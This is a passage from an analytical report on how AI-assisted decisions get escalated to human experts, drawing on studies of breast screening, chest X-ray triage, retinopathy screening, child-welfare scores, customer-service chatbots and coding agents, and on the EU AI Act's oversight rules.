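The third experiment let participants request an opinion by clicking a button. Only 34% to 39% of those who had the button ever used it. When the available opinions mostly agreed with the AI, these users requested one on 47% of the reviews the AI got right and 51% of those it got wrong. When the opinions mostly disagreed with the AI, the figures were 37% and 43%. Participants therefore had at most a slight sense of when the AI was wrong, and the difference could be due to chance.

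Requested opinions still showed some promise. Lu and colleagues compared the 31 people who asked for opinions that mostly agreed with the AI with similar people who had no such option. Those who asked accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% in the other group, and did not reject significantly more of its right ones. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but this difference was not significant with so few people. Those who chose to ask may also have differed from the others in ways the matching missed.

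Having an AI may make people less inclined to consult each other. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), participants read ten descriptions of work tasks, eight done with AI and two without. Using a language model reduced their stated intention to seek help from colleagues. People may act differently at work than they say they would in an imagined task, but if the effect is real, an organization that relies on staff to escalate cases could see fewer escalations after introducing an AI.

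None of these experiments gave users someone more expert to send a case to. The film reviewers could consult only other crowdworkers, and in the photograph experiment people could delegate only to the AI. The experiments show that people find it hard to choose which cases to pass on, but they don't show how much a good specialist would make up for poor choices.

### Hand-overs in customer service

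*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, that compared hand-overs started by software with hand-overs started by workers. The study covered 647 customer service workers in August 2024. The company randomly chose about half of them to supervise an AI agent that answered routine customer chats. Software monitored these chats and alerted the worker if the AI couldn't handle a request or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in before any alert. The paper calls both kinds of hand-over escalations, but the worker was taking a case over from the AI, not passing it to someone more senior.

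The table compares 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

| How the hand-over began | Share of chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back with the same problem | Customer rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert that the AI couldn't handle a request | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Alert that the customer was frustrated | 9% | 41% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
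| Worker stepped in before any alert | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (may be chance) | Down 0.52 |
| No hand-over | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Workers made less effort after an alert that a customer was frustrated. They replied more slowly, sent fewer messages, and did less to find out what was wrong or suggest a solution. Wang and colleagues think workers saw these chats as already lost, because the alerts tended to come after the customer had been frustrated for some time. Alerts about requests the AI couldn't handle came earlier, as did most of the workers' own interventions. Workers put in about the same effort after those alerts as when they stepped in themselves, which suggests that the timing of a hand-over matters more than who starts it.

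The company randomized which workers had the AI, but not how each hand-over began. A frustrated customer would probably give a low rating whoever took over, and matching with similar chats can't fully correct for that. So the results are better evidence that late hand-overs go badly than that the same chats would have gone better if handed over earlier.

### Who should start the hand-over

Software can check every case, doesn't get tired and applies the same threshold each time. In the photograph experiment, the AI's confidence was a much better guide to its own errors than people's certainty was to theirs. But software can't flag errors it makes with high confidence, or take account of things missing from its data.

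Users can notice both kinds of problem, especially if they know of a group of cases where the AI tends to fail and the confidence score doesn't reflect it. They are less reliable at judging how hard a case is for themselves, and many never ask for help even when it takes one click. Seeing the AI's answer can also sway their judgement.

Letting either the software or the user hand over a case can help if they notice different errors. Suppose 1,000 cases include 100 errors that a specialist would correct. The software flags half of these errors and 10% of the other 900 cases. The user flags 40% of the errors and 5% of the other cases, independently of the software.

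| Who can start a hand-over | Errors that reach the specialist | Other cases sent | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| User only | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Either | 70 | about 130 | about 200 |

Adding the user's referrals to the software's takes about 60 more consultations and catches 20 more errors. That rate of about one in three is nearly as good as the software's 50 in 140. But if the user caught only errors that the software had already flagged, the extra consultations would correct nothing. An organization therefore gains most from users' referrals by asking users to look for problems the software can't detect, rather than to refer whatever seems difficult.

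The pink spot is one such case. If the AI is confident that the spot is benign, only the general practitioner can start the hand-over, and only if the clinic authorizes them to refer the patient and doesn't penalize them for doing so.

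## Medical screening programmes that route cases with AI

Breast screening programmes already hand over doubtful cases routinely. European guidelines recommend that two people read every mammogram, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the UK, if the two readers disagree about recalling a woman for more tests, other readers settle the case in arbitration, and some centres arbitrate every recall (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*). Germany's programme also uses two readers and, where necessary, a consensus conference, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. An AI can therefore change how many people read an exam, or which exams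 go to arbitration, without requiring a new service.

Programmes also have reasons to want fewer readings. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings. The UK also has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs.

### One reader or two

The largest test of routing is the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned about 105,900 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, software gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. Exams scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two.

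*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The counts of readings and detected cancers come from an earlier report on the trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

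| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support, and the AI group had no clear excess of interval cancers. This was a non-inferiority trial, in which the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, which is within that limit, but the trial does not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers.

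The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may partly reflect the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Even with as many interval cancers as the other group, the AI group's sensitivity would have risen to about 78%, because screening found 76 more cancers. Of those 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, though about half of the 23 were high-grade.

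MASAI also did not test routing alone. Radiologists saw the AI's risk score for every exam, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could also see marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Removing a second reader saves work but is unlikely to find more cancers, so the extra detections probably came from this information. The routing may have contributed indirectly, since a radiologist who knows a list contains many cancers may look harder. Lång and colleagues intended this effect and hoped it would also reduce false alarms on the low-risk list.

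Their earlier analysis, of the first 80,000 women, shows where radiologists found cancers in the AI group. The last column is based on 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues use.

| Risk score | Exams | Cancers found | Exams per cancer | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (one reader) | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 | about 100 hours |
| 8–9 (one reader) | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | about 4 hours |
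| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | about half an hour |

A 44% cut in screen reading does more to relieve a shortage of radiologists where they spend more of their time on screening. In Norway, radiologists at the 16 breast centres spent about 9% of their working days reading screening mammograms in 2024, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*. A 44% cut there would free about 4% of their time, or roughly three full-time posts nationwide.

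### No reader for low-risk exams

Since finding each cancer among the lowest-scoring exams takes 100 hours of reading, a programme might decide that nobody should read those exams. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on AITIC, a trial of this approach with 31,301 women in Spain. In the AI strategy, exams that the AI classified as low-risk counted as normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Radiologists also read every exam in the usual way, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same women.

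The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers (7.3 per 1,000 women instead of 6.3). It also led to 14.8% more recalls, so it failed the trial's non-inferiority test on recalls. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the recall rate as 5.5% instead of 4.8%, but wrongly reports that the strategy passed the test.

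For every 1,000 women, the AI strategy found one more cancer and recalled about seven more women than standard reading did. About one recall in seven or eight led to a cancer diagnosis under standard reading, so the additional recalls found cancer at about the same rate. That exchange might suit a programme with spare capacity for follow-up tests better than one with a long waiting list. The extra recalls must have come from the exams that radiologists read with AI support, because an exam that the triage counts as normal never leads to a recall.

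The results also depended on the equipment. With ordinary digital mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, neither rate changed much, but the workload still fell by 65.5%.

MASAI provides an estimate of how many cancers a programme misses when nobody reads the low-risk exams, since it and the Spanish trial used version 1.7 of the same software. A single radiologist found six cancers among MASAI's 30,464 exams with scores of 1 to 7. Without that radiologist, those cancers would have gone undetected until symptoms appeared or the next screening. The estimate is rough because the Spanish trial set aside a somewhat smaller share of its exams.

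### Sending disagreements to senior readers

An AI can also prompt another reading where people may have missed something. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a Scottish study that tested this on 10,889 women. Two people read each mammogram, with arbitration if they disagreed, and none of them could see the AI's output. If they decided against recall but the AI flagged the case for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed it and could see the areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

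This happened in 1,345 cases, about one in eight. The senior readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. Seven of the 11 were invasive. In four of the 11 cases, the human readers had earlier disagreed and arbiters had not recalled the woman.

| Time for the extra review | Cases | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
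| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The recorded reviews took at most about 18 hours in total, counting each at the longest time in its row. With three readers present, that is at most about 54 hours of expert time, or about five hours for each extra cancer. Senior readers could dismiss most cases quickly because they had information that the AI lacked. In more than half of the cases they dismissed, earlier mammograms showed that the suspicious area had not changed.

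De Vries and colleagues also estimated how much work a programme could save if the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed not to recall. After accounting for the extra reviews, this would reduce human readings by 31% with one senior reader per review, but by only 19% with three. These estimates come from a simulation in GEMINI that assumes first readers would make the same decisions if they knew there might be no second reader. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, however, the AI's involvement did affect clinicians.

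Senior readers can also dismiss an AI's correct warnings. Warren and colleagues studied mammograms taken several years earlier from 50,000 women at two London centres, so they knew who had later developed cancer. They replaced the second reader's opinion with an AI's and had pairs of experienced readers arbitrate the cases again. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the interval cancers, compared with 15% for the two original readers. After arbitration, 9% were still flagged with the AI and 6% with the two original readers.

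The arbiters overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. Researchers had a record of the cancer's position in 84 of these cases. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbiters had some reason to reject its warning. In 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbiters still decided not to recall the woman. Arbitration was much better at removing false alarms. It raised specificity in the AI group from 88.2% to 96.8%, slightly above the level for two human readers.

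An expert who receives a case therefore adds little if they can't recognise what the AI found. GEMINI's senior readers had instructions to recall women even for subtle changes, which may have helped them accept more of the AI's correct warnings. But GEMINI has no follow-up yet on the women they did not recall, so nobody knows how many cancers the readers dismissed.

Using an AI as second reader also moves work from ordinary readers to arbiters. Warren and colleagues found that screen readings fell by 46% while arbitrations rose by 53%. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the one that already arbitrated every recall. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, reports changes in arbitration from a fall of 29% to a rise of 305%. The largest rise came from a study by Marinovich and colleagues, in which a stricter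 threshold for the AI's recalls reduced the increase to 113%. If arbiters are already busy, the extra cases can create the kind of queue described earlier, even though the programme needs fewer readings overall.

### Setting aside normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays usually have no second reader, but hospitals can use an AI to decide which ones a radiologist should report first. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial AI at five British hospital sites for a year. The trial was silent, meaning the AI analysed X-rays as they arrived but its results did not affect anyone's care.

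The AI classified 12,422 of the 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. Radiologists' reports agreed with most of these classifications (18.5% of all X-rays), so hospitals could have put nearly a fifth of the total at the back of the queue. But the AI also labelled about two thirds of the normal X-rays as abnormal (a specificity of only 35%), and those would have stayed in the main queue with the X-rays of patients who were ill.

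Experts reviewed the disagreements and found 31 cases in which the AI had missed something clinically significant, mostly subtle lesions or lesions that overlapped with other structures. Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 out of all 63,083 X-rays. For a hospital deciding which X-rays to set aside, the more useful figure is 31 out of the 12,422 that the AI called normal, or about one in 400.

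Since the experts reviewed only disagreements, the count leaves out anything that both the AI and the radiologist missed. However, a radiologist would still eventually report the X-rays at the back of the queue, so for most of the 31 patients the harm would come from the delay and would depend on whether the queue lasts hours or weeks.

### When the AI refuses an image

The breast programmes must also handle exams that the AI can't assess. Their experience differs sharply from that of eye clinics in Thailand, where Google introduced an AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of these clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

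Before the AI was introduced, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, usually at another location. Most of the nurses Beede and colleagues interviewed felt they could tell whether an eye was diseased, but not how badly. They sent normal-looking images in batches and typically got results one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying images by instant message and got an answer within days, occasionally hours.

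The AI could give a result in less than ten minutes, but its designers had set it to reject poor photographs. Nurses often worked in bad light and screened dozens of patients an hour. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the AI rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Patients whose photographs it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the photograph showed a healthy eye. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs.

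That journey would have been long for many patients. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, half of them in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Most patients lived at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise. Under the old system, a specialist could at least have looked at the imperfect photograph before anyone asked the patient to travel.

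| Setting | Share the AI did not assess | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 0.8% of exams | Two radiologists read the exam as usual |
| London study by Warren and colleagues | 8.7% of exams | Two people would still read the exam |
| GEMINI | 10.4% of exams | Routine double reading continued |
| Thai eye clinics | More than 20% of images | The patient had to visit a specialist elsewhere |

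In the breast programmes, a woman whose exam the AI can't assess gets the same care as before the AI was introduced. In the Thai clinics, most of the burden fell on the patient when the AI rejected an image. The designers could have reduced that burden by having the AI reject fewer images, sending rejected images to a remote specialist, or letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases. Google's team was considering the last of these in 2020.

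*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger Thai study, which ran until March 2020 and had regional specialists check every image. This protected patients from the AI's mistakes but left the specialists with just as many images to read. The study referred 31.5% of its 7,651 patients, including those with signs of disease or poor eyesight as well as those with unusable images.

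The technology has spread since then. Google says in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* that its eye system has screened more than 200,000 patients worldwide, and Thailand's health ministry has registered a trial to expand AI eye screening. It is less clear whether fewer patients now make unnecessary journeys. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of several such programmes, found that patients were more likely to attend a referral appointment after AI screening. But the studies lacked data on unusable images, so the review could not estimate how many patients dropped out because of them. It also cites an earlier survey of the research, in which about 31 studies had left such images out of their results.

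### Disease risk and AI error are different things

Most of these programmes sort exams by how likely the patient is to be ill, not by how likely the AI is to be wrong. Unlike CoDoC, they do not compare the AI's record with a clinician's at each score.

For a rare disease, sorting by risk is much like sorting by confidence. In the early MASAI analysis, radiologists found cancer in 0.02% of exams with scores of 1 to 7, 7% of those with a score of 10, and 28% of the riskiest 1% of exams. A low score is therefore a confident prediction that the woman is healthy, while a high score means that cancer is a real possibility but still less likely than not. Giving high-scoring exams more attention makes sense if the scores are right.

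Like any confidence threshold, this fails when the AI is confidently wrong, because a cancer it doesn't recognise gets a low score and fewer radiologists read the mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same software gave its top score to 87–90% of screen-detected cancers but only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms of the other 55%. A second reader could have caught only some of these cancers, since other research found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in only 20–30% of interval cancers.

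Knowing the AI's failure regions could make better use of the second reader. Suppose that one reader finds 80% of cancers and a second reader finds half of what the first one missed. Suppose also that a programme has two groups of exams with low scores:

| Group | Exams | Cancers | Extra cancers a second reader would find | Second readings per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exams | 36,000 | 36 | 3.6 | 10,000 |
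| Exams in a failure region | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |

A rule based only on the score gives both groups one reader, but a second reading is ten times as productive in the failure region as in the other group. It is also more than twice as productive there as under universal double reading, which takes 2,300 readings per cancer. These figures assume that people read exams in the failure region as well as any others. If the cancers there are as hard for people to see as for the AI, the programme would need a different test instead of another reader.

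Programmes already send some groups of cases to people regardless of what the AI might predict. Warren and colleagues' AI did not assess women with breast implants or exams with an unusual number of images, so those would go to two people. But these groups reflect the limits of what developers designed the AI to handle, not a record of its mistakes.

Learning from an AI's mistakes which kinds of exam it reads poorly takes a lot of data, because cancers are rare. In the study by Warren and colleagues, sensitivity on images from Siemens machines was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI than with two human readers. A programme could easily send all Siemens exams to two people, but the estimate rests on 35 cancers, and the true difference could be anywhere from zero to 14 points. Of the 29 groups in the study, 25 had fewer than 300 cancers. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity held across age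 groups and levels of breast density, which offers some reassurance about two obvious places to look for failures.

Cancers that an AI misses can also be dangerous. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, another British study of AI as a second reader, identified 40 cancers that two people found but one person paired with the AI missed. The researchers classed 35 of them as high-risk. Programmes could collect such cases and look for shared features, especially ones that staff can see before anyone reads the exam.

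Until a programme has that evidence, the radiologists who read the exams are most likely to notice a pattern. In MASAI, they could act on it. A radiologist reading alone could recall a woman despite a low score, or take the exam to a consensus meeting where two radiologists decided together. In the early analysis, radiologists recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 of them because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. The AI had access only to the images. If nobody reads low-risk exams, as in the Spanish strategy, radiologists can't apply what they know about what the AI tends to miss to those exams, so the programme has to build that knowledge into its routing rule beforehand.

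## Workplaces where the extra actions are missing

Breast screening programmes could send doubtful exams to a second radiologist because they already employed one. Other workplaces add an AI when nobody is available to take its doubtful cases, or when a supervisor or specialist can help only in theory. Knowing about an AI's errors is of little use to someone who has no better action available.

### A test for whether an action is real

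Sending a case to someone else is a real option only if it meets six conditions. The examples use the case of the general practitioner and the pink spot.

| Condition | How it can fail | What the doctor is left with |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient is more accurate on these cases | The only colleague available reads such spots no better than the AI | An answer no better than the AI's, so the doctor could have accepted that |
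| The doctor can reach the recipient before the decision is due | The dermatologist replies next week, and the doctor has to tell the patient something today | Accept or override today |
| The recipient has free capacity | The referral joins a queue that never clears | The AI's answer or the doctor's own, for as long as the queue lasts |
| The recipient has authority | The dermatologist can advise, but the clinic pays for a biopsy only if the AI labels the spot suspicious | The AI's answer |
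| The sender faces no penalty | The clinic marks down doctors who refer often | Accept or override, because the doctor stops referring |
| Waiting does tolerable harm | The disease could spread before the appointment | Accept or override at once |

The doctor may still be able to gather more evidence, but a test must likewise be informative, available in time and affordable.

A route can also work for only some cases. In the 1,000-case example, sending all 200 cases in the failure region to the specialist adds 60 right answers. If the specialist replies in time on only half of them, and the user accepts the AI's answer on the rest, the gain falls to 30. If users also hold back half of their referrals because managers disapprove of them, the gain falls to 15.

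### Blood clots in the lungs

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies the introduction of an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at eight sites of one American hospital system, and include the years before the AI was introduced. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist an alert with the suspicious area marked.

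Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive readings in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in only 2–3% of the cases where the AI found none.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations for the fall. Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The hospital's incentives may also have favoured agreement, since a missed clot can lead to a lawsuit. The rejection rate can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures whether the radiologist agreed with the AI, not which of them was right.

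The hospitals did have one escalation route, in which a resident or fellow (a doctor in training) could make a preliminary reading before a senior radiologist reviewed and signed the report. But the study describes no further route for a senior radiologist who doubted the AI. They could presumably ask a colleague, but the data would show only whether the final report agreed with the AI. Unrecorded second opinions could therefore explain some of the fall in rejections.

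Any second opinion would have to come quickly, because more than 30% of patients with an untreated clot die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who are treated. The average time from ordering a scan to a diagnosis was about 3.6 hours. About a third of the scans were done at night, when colleagues may be harder to reach. Radiologists rejected 15.4% of positive readings at night and 18.5% during the day, but the difference could be due to chance.

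The radiologist and the AI disagreed on only 3.3% of scans, so another radiologist could feasibly read every disagreement, which would add about three readings per 100 scans. But the second radiologist might not be more accurate than the first. Even after five years of using the AI, some radiologists rejected half of its positive readings and others almost none, so the outcome could depend heavily on who gave the second opinion.

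Another scan is also possible. Of the patients whose positive AI reading a radiologist had rejected, about 26 had another scan within 30 days. The radiologist's and the AI's readings of that scan both showed a clot in eight patients and no clot in 17. Clots can form or dissolve between scans, so the later scan doesn't show which reading of the first scan was right.

### Child-welfare call screening

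When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be in danger, a call screener recommends whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, software has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on official records about the family. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the first 17 months, when the highest-risk reports were labeled "mandatory screen-in" and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one.

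A software fault gave some reports the wrong score, so the researchers could compare the score that workers saw with the one they should have seen. The county investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had it because of the fault. Workers also caught scores that were too low. Among reports showing a score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After investigating, they offered services in more than half of the cases scored too low and 15% of the others.

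These workers improved on the AI mostly by overriding it, which they could do because they had better information. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the correct records. They had also learned to judge reports before the software existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether newer staff would do as well.

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 of the county's screeners and supervisors. Some of them knew in detail how the score could be wrong. For example, they knew that parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, and believed that each report raises the score even if the child is safe.

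A supervisor makes the final decision on every report and can ask the screener to gather more information, for example by calling the person who made the report again. Screeners can therefore reach someone with the authority to decide. Neither study measured whether supervisors are more accurate than screeners. Supervisors may know less about a case, because they work from a written account of a call that someone else took.

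The approval rule also differs from escalation, because the worker is asking for permission to disagree with the software rather than for help with a hard case. The rule makes disagreeing harder, but only when the score is high. According to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), some screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree. However, an earlier study cited in the review found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins.

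By 2024 the county had defaults for both investigation and dismissal. The software preselects an investigation if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household. It preselects dismissal if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they do so regularly.

Some counties in Colorado use a team instead. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial there with 4,681 children. About five workers, including at least one supervisor, discussed each report and had to decide unanimously. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could also see a risk score. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, without increasing the share of reports that the county investigated. The benefits were concentrated in complex reports, including those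 on which workers had expressed uncertainty.

The score did not take the new allegation into account, so the workers again had information that the software lacked. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score drew their attention to this kind of information, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. When a team reviews a case, nobody has to decide to escalate it, because several people already see it. But teams discussed the families in both halves of the trial, so the result shows the benefit of adding a score to the discussion, not of having a team.

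Discussing a case as a team also doesn't guarantee careful review. *Sibyl* (2021) reports that teams in a Colorado county reached a decision after one or two minutes. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored scores in the middle of the range. When a score differed from their own view, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision. That criticism is often correct, but people can also use it to dismiss an accurate score.

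### Chatbots that hand over to staff

Customer service systems usually include a person who can take over. In the Alibaba experiment described earlier, workers took 65% of chats over from the AI agent. They had the skill and authority to deal with requests the AI couldn't handle, but some hand-overs came too late.

Workers' capacity and pay may also have mattered. They handled about three chats at once on average. Wang and colleagues report that workers earned the same for a chat assigned to the AI whether or not they stepped in, while a quality bonus applied to their other chats. A worker who took over early therefore did more work for the same pay. Some workers still stepped in before any alert, and the experiment didn't test whether better pay would have made this more common.

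A chatbot's time costs a company little, so late hand-overs are a natural result. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a mathematical model of a service centre, assumes that a chatbot tries everything its developers have programmed before it transfers the customer to an expert. The chatbot in the model also can't brief the expert, who has to start from nothing. The company spends little until the transfer, but by then the customer has lost time on every failed attempt.

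How often a chatbot offers to transfer people can be a poor guide to how many get through. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a live test of a redesigned assistant. The share of replies that put a customer through to a person on request fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, and the share that offered to do so fell from 9.6% to 2.5%. But the overall rate of hand-overs to people barely changed (8.6% to 8.2%). The researchers take this as evidence that the new version doesn't withhold help from people who need it. The steady rate is reassuring about how many customers got through, but those customers may not have been the ones whose problems the assistant was getting wrong.

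### Software agents that stop to ask

An AI agent that writes software can defer to its user by stopping to ask a question, but the user may know less about the question than the agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped during about 500,000 turns. The first two columns below give the most common reasons, and the last is an assessment of what a user needs in order to respond well.

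| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Enough technical knowledge to compare them, unless the choice is a matter of taste |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The ability to run the test or find the result |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | To know what they want |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | To have the access |
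| To get approval before acting | 11% | The ability to foresee what the action will do |

The user is almost always the right person to ask about vague requests and missing access, which make up a quarter of the stops. Nearly half of the stops are choices between approaches or requests for approval. In these cases, a user without technical training may agree to whatever the agent recommends, which adds a person's approval without improving the decision.

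Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it can partly detect its own uncertainty. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code may be stopping at the wrong moments, and the figures don't measure the quality of users' answers. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

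Users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Users most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or a correction, so at least some of them have information that the agent lacks.

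If the user can't judge a question, the agent would have to reach someone else. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a standard way to do this. The agent states why it is abstaining, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies, and the software escalates the question to a suitable person or group. For smaller questions, the agent can ask a person to choose from a list, with a default that applies if nobody answers in time. The default keeps work moving, but if the person is away, the agent's own choice takes effect as if they had accepted it.

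### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limitations, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or override its output, and stop it. In this report's terms, the law requires error knowledge and the power to override, but generally not access to a better decision-maker. A clinic could comply fully and still leave the general practitioner with no one to ask about the pink spot.

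The article makes one exception, for systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses can be exempt. Article 26 requires organizations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include a specialist to consult, but the Act doesn't specify this.

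None of this applies to high-risk systems yet, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, which would usually include medical devices.

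### Experiments that allow only two actions

Many laboratory studies of error knowledge also let people only accept or override the AI's answer. Such a study can find no benefit from teaching people about the AI's errors even when the teaching works. Suppose researchers ran the 1,000-case example as an experiment and successfully taught half of the participants exactly where the AI fails. If everyone chose the best available action, both groups would accept every answer and be right 88% of the time. The same teaching would improve results if participants could also consult a specialist on a limited number of cases.

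The hotel review task in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues comes close to this situation, since people working alone did barely better than guessing. A null result in such a study shows only that the knowledge didn't help people who had no better answer. It might still help someone who could turn to a good specialist.

It also doesn't show that a specialist would have helped. Participants may not have learned where the AI fails, or the study may have been too small to detect a benefit. Even with the option to pass cases on, they might have chosen the wrong ones, as people did when they could delegate photographs to an AI. To separate these possibilities, researchers could test whether participants recognize the cases where the AI fails, measure their accuracy on those cases without the AI, and let a random half of them pass cases to a recipient whose accuracy on such cases is known.

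Kawakami and colleagues question how much crowdworkers' decisions on simulated tasks can reveal about complex professional work. The call screeners could check records, consult colleagues and ring the caller back, but most experiments offer participants none of these options.

### Uses that don't require a referral

Knowing where an AI fails can be valuable even when the person who knows it can't use it to handle the current case better. In the 1,000-case example, if developers used this knowledge to raise the AI's accuracy in the failure region from 60% to 80%, the AI would get 40 more answers right in every later 1,000 cases, without any consultations.

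Allegheny County made several changes like this to its software. It fixed the fault that produced wrong scores. It also stopped predicting whether someone would report the family again, because a high score on that measure could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. In 2018, at workers' request, the developers added the type of allegation to the information used to calculate the score.

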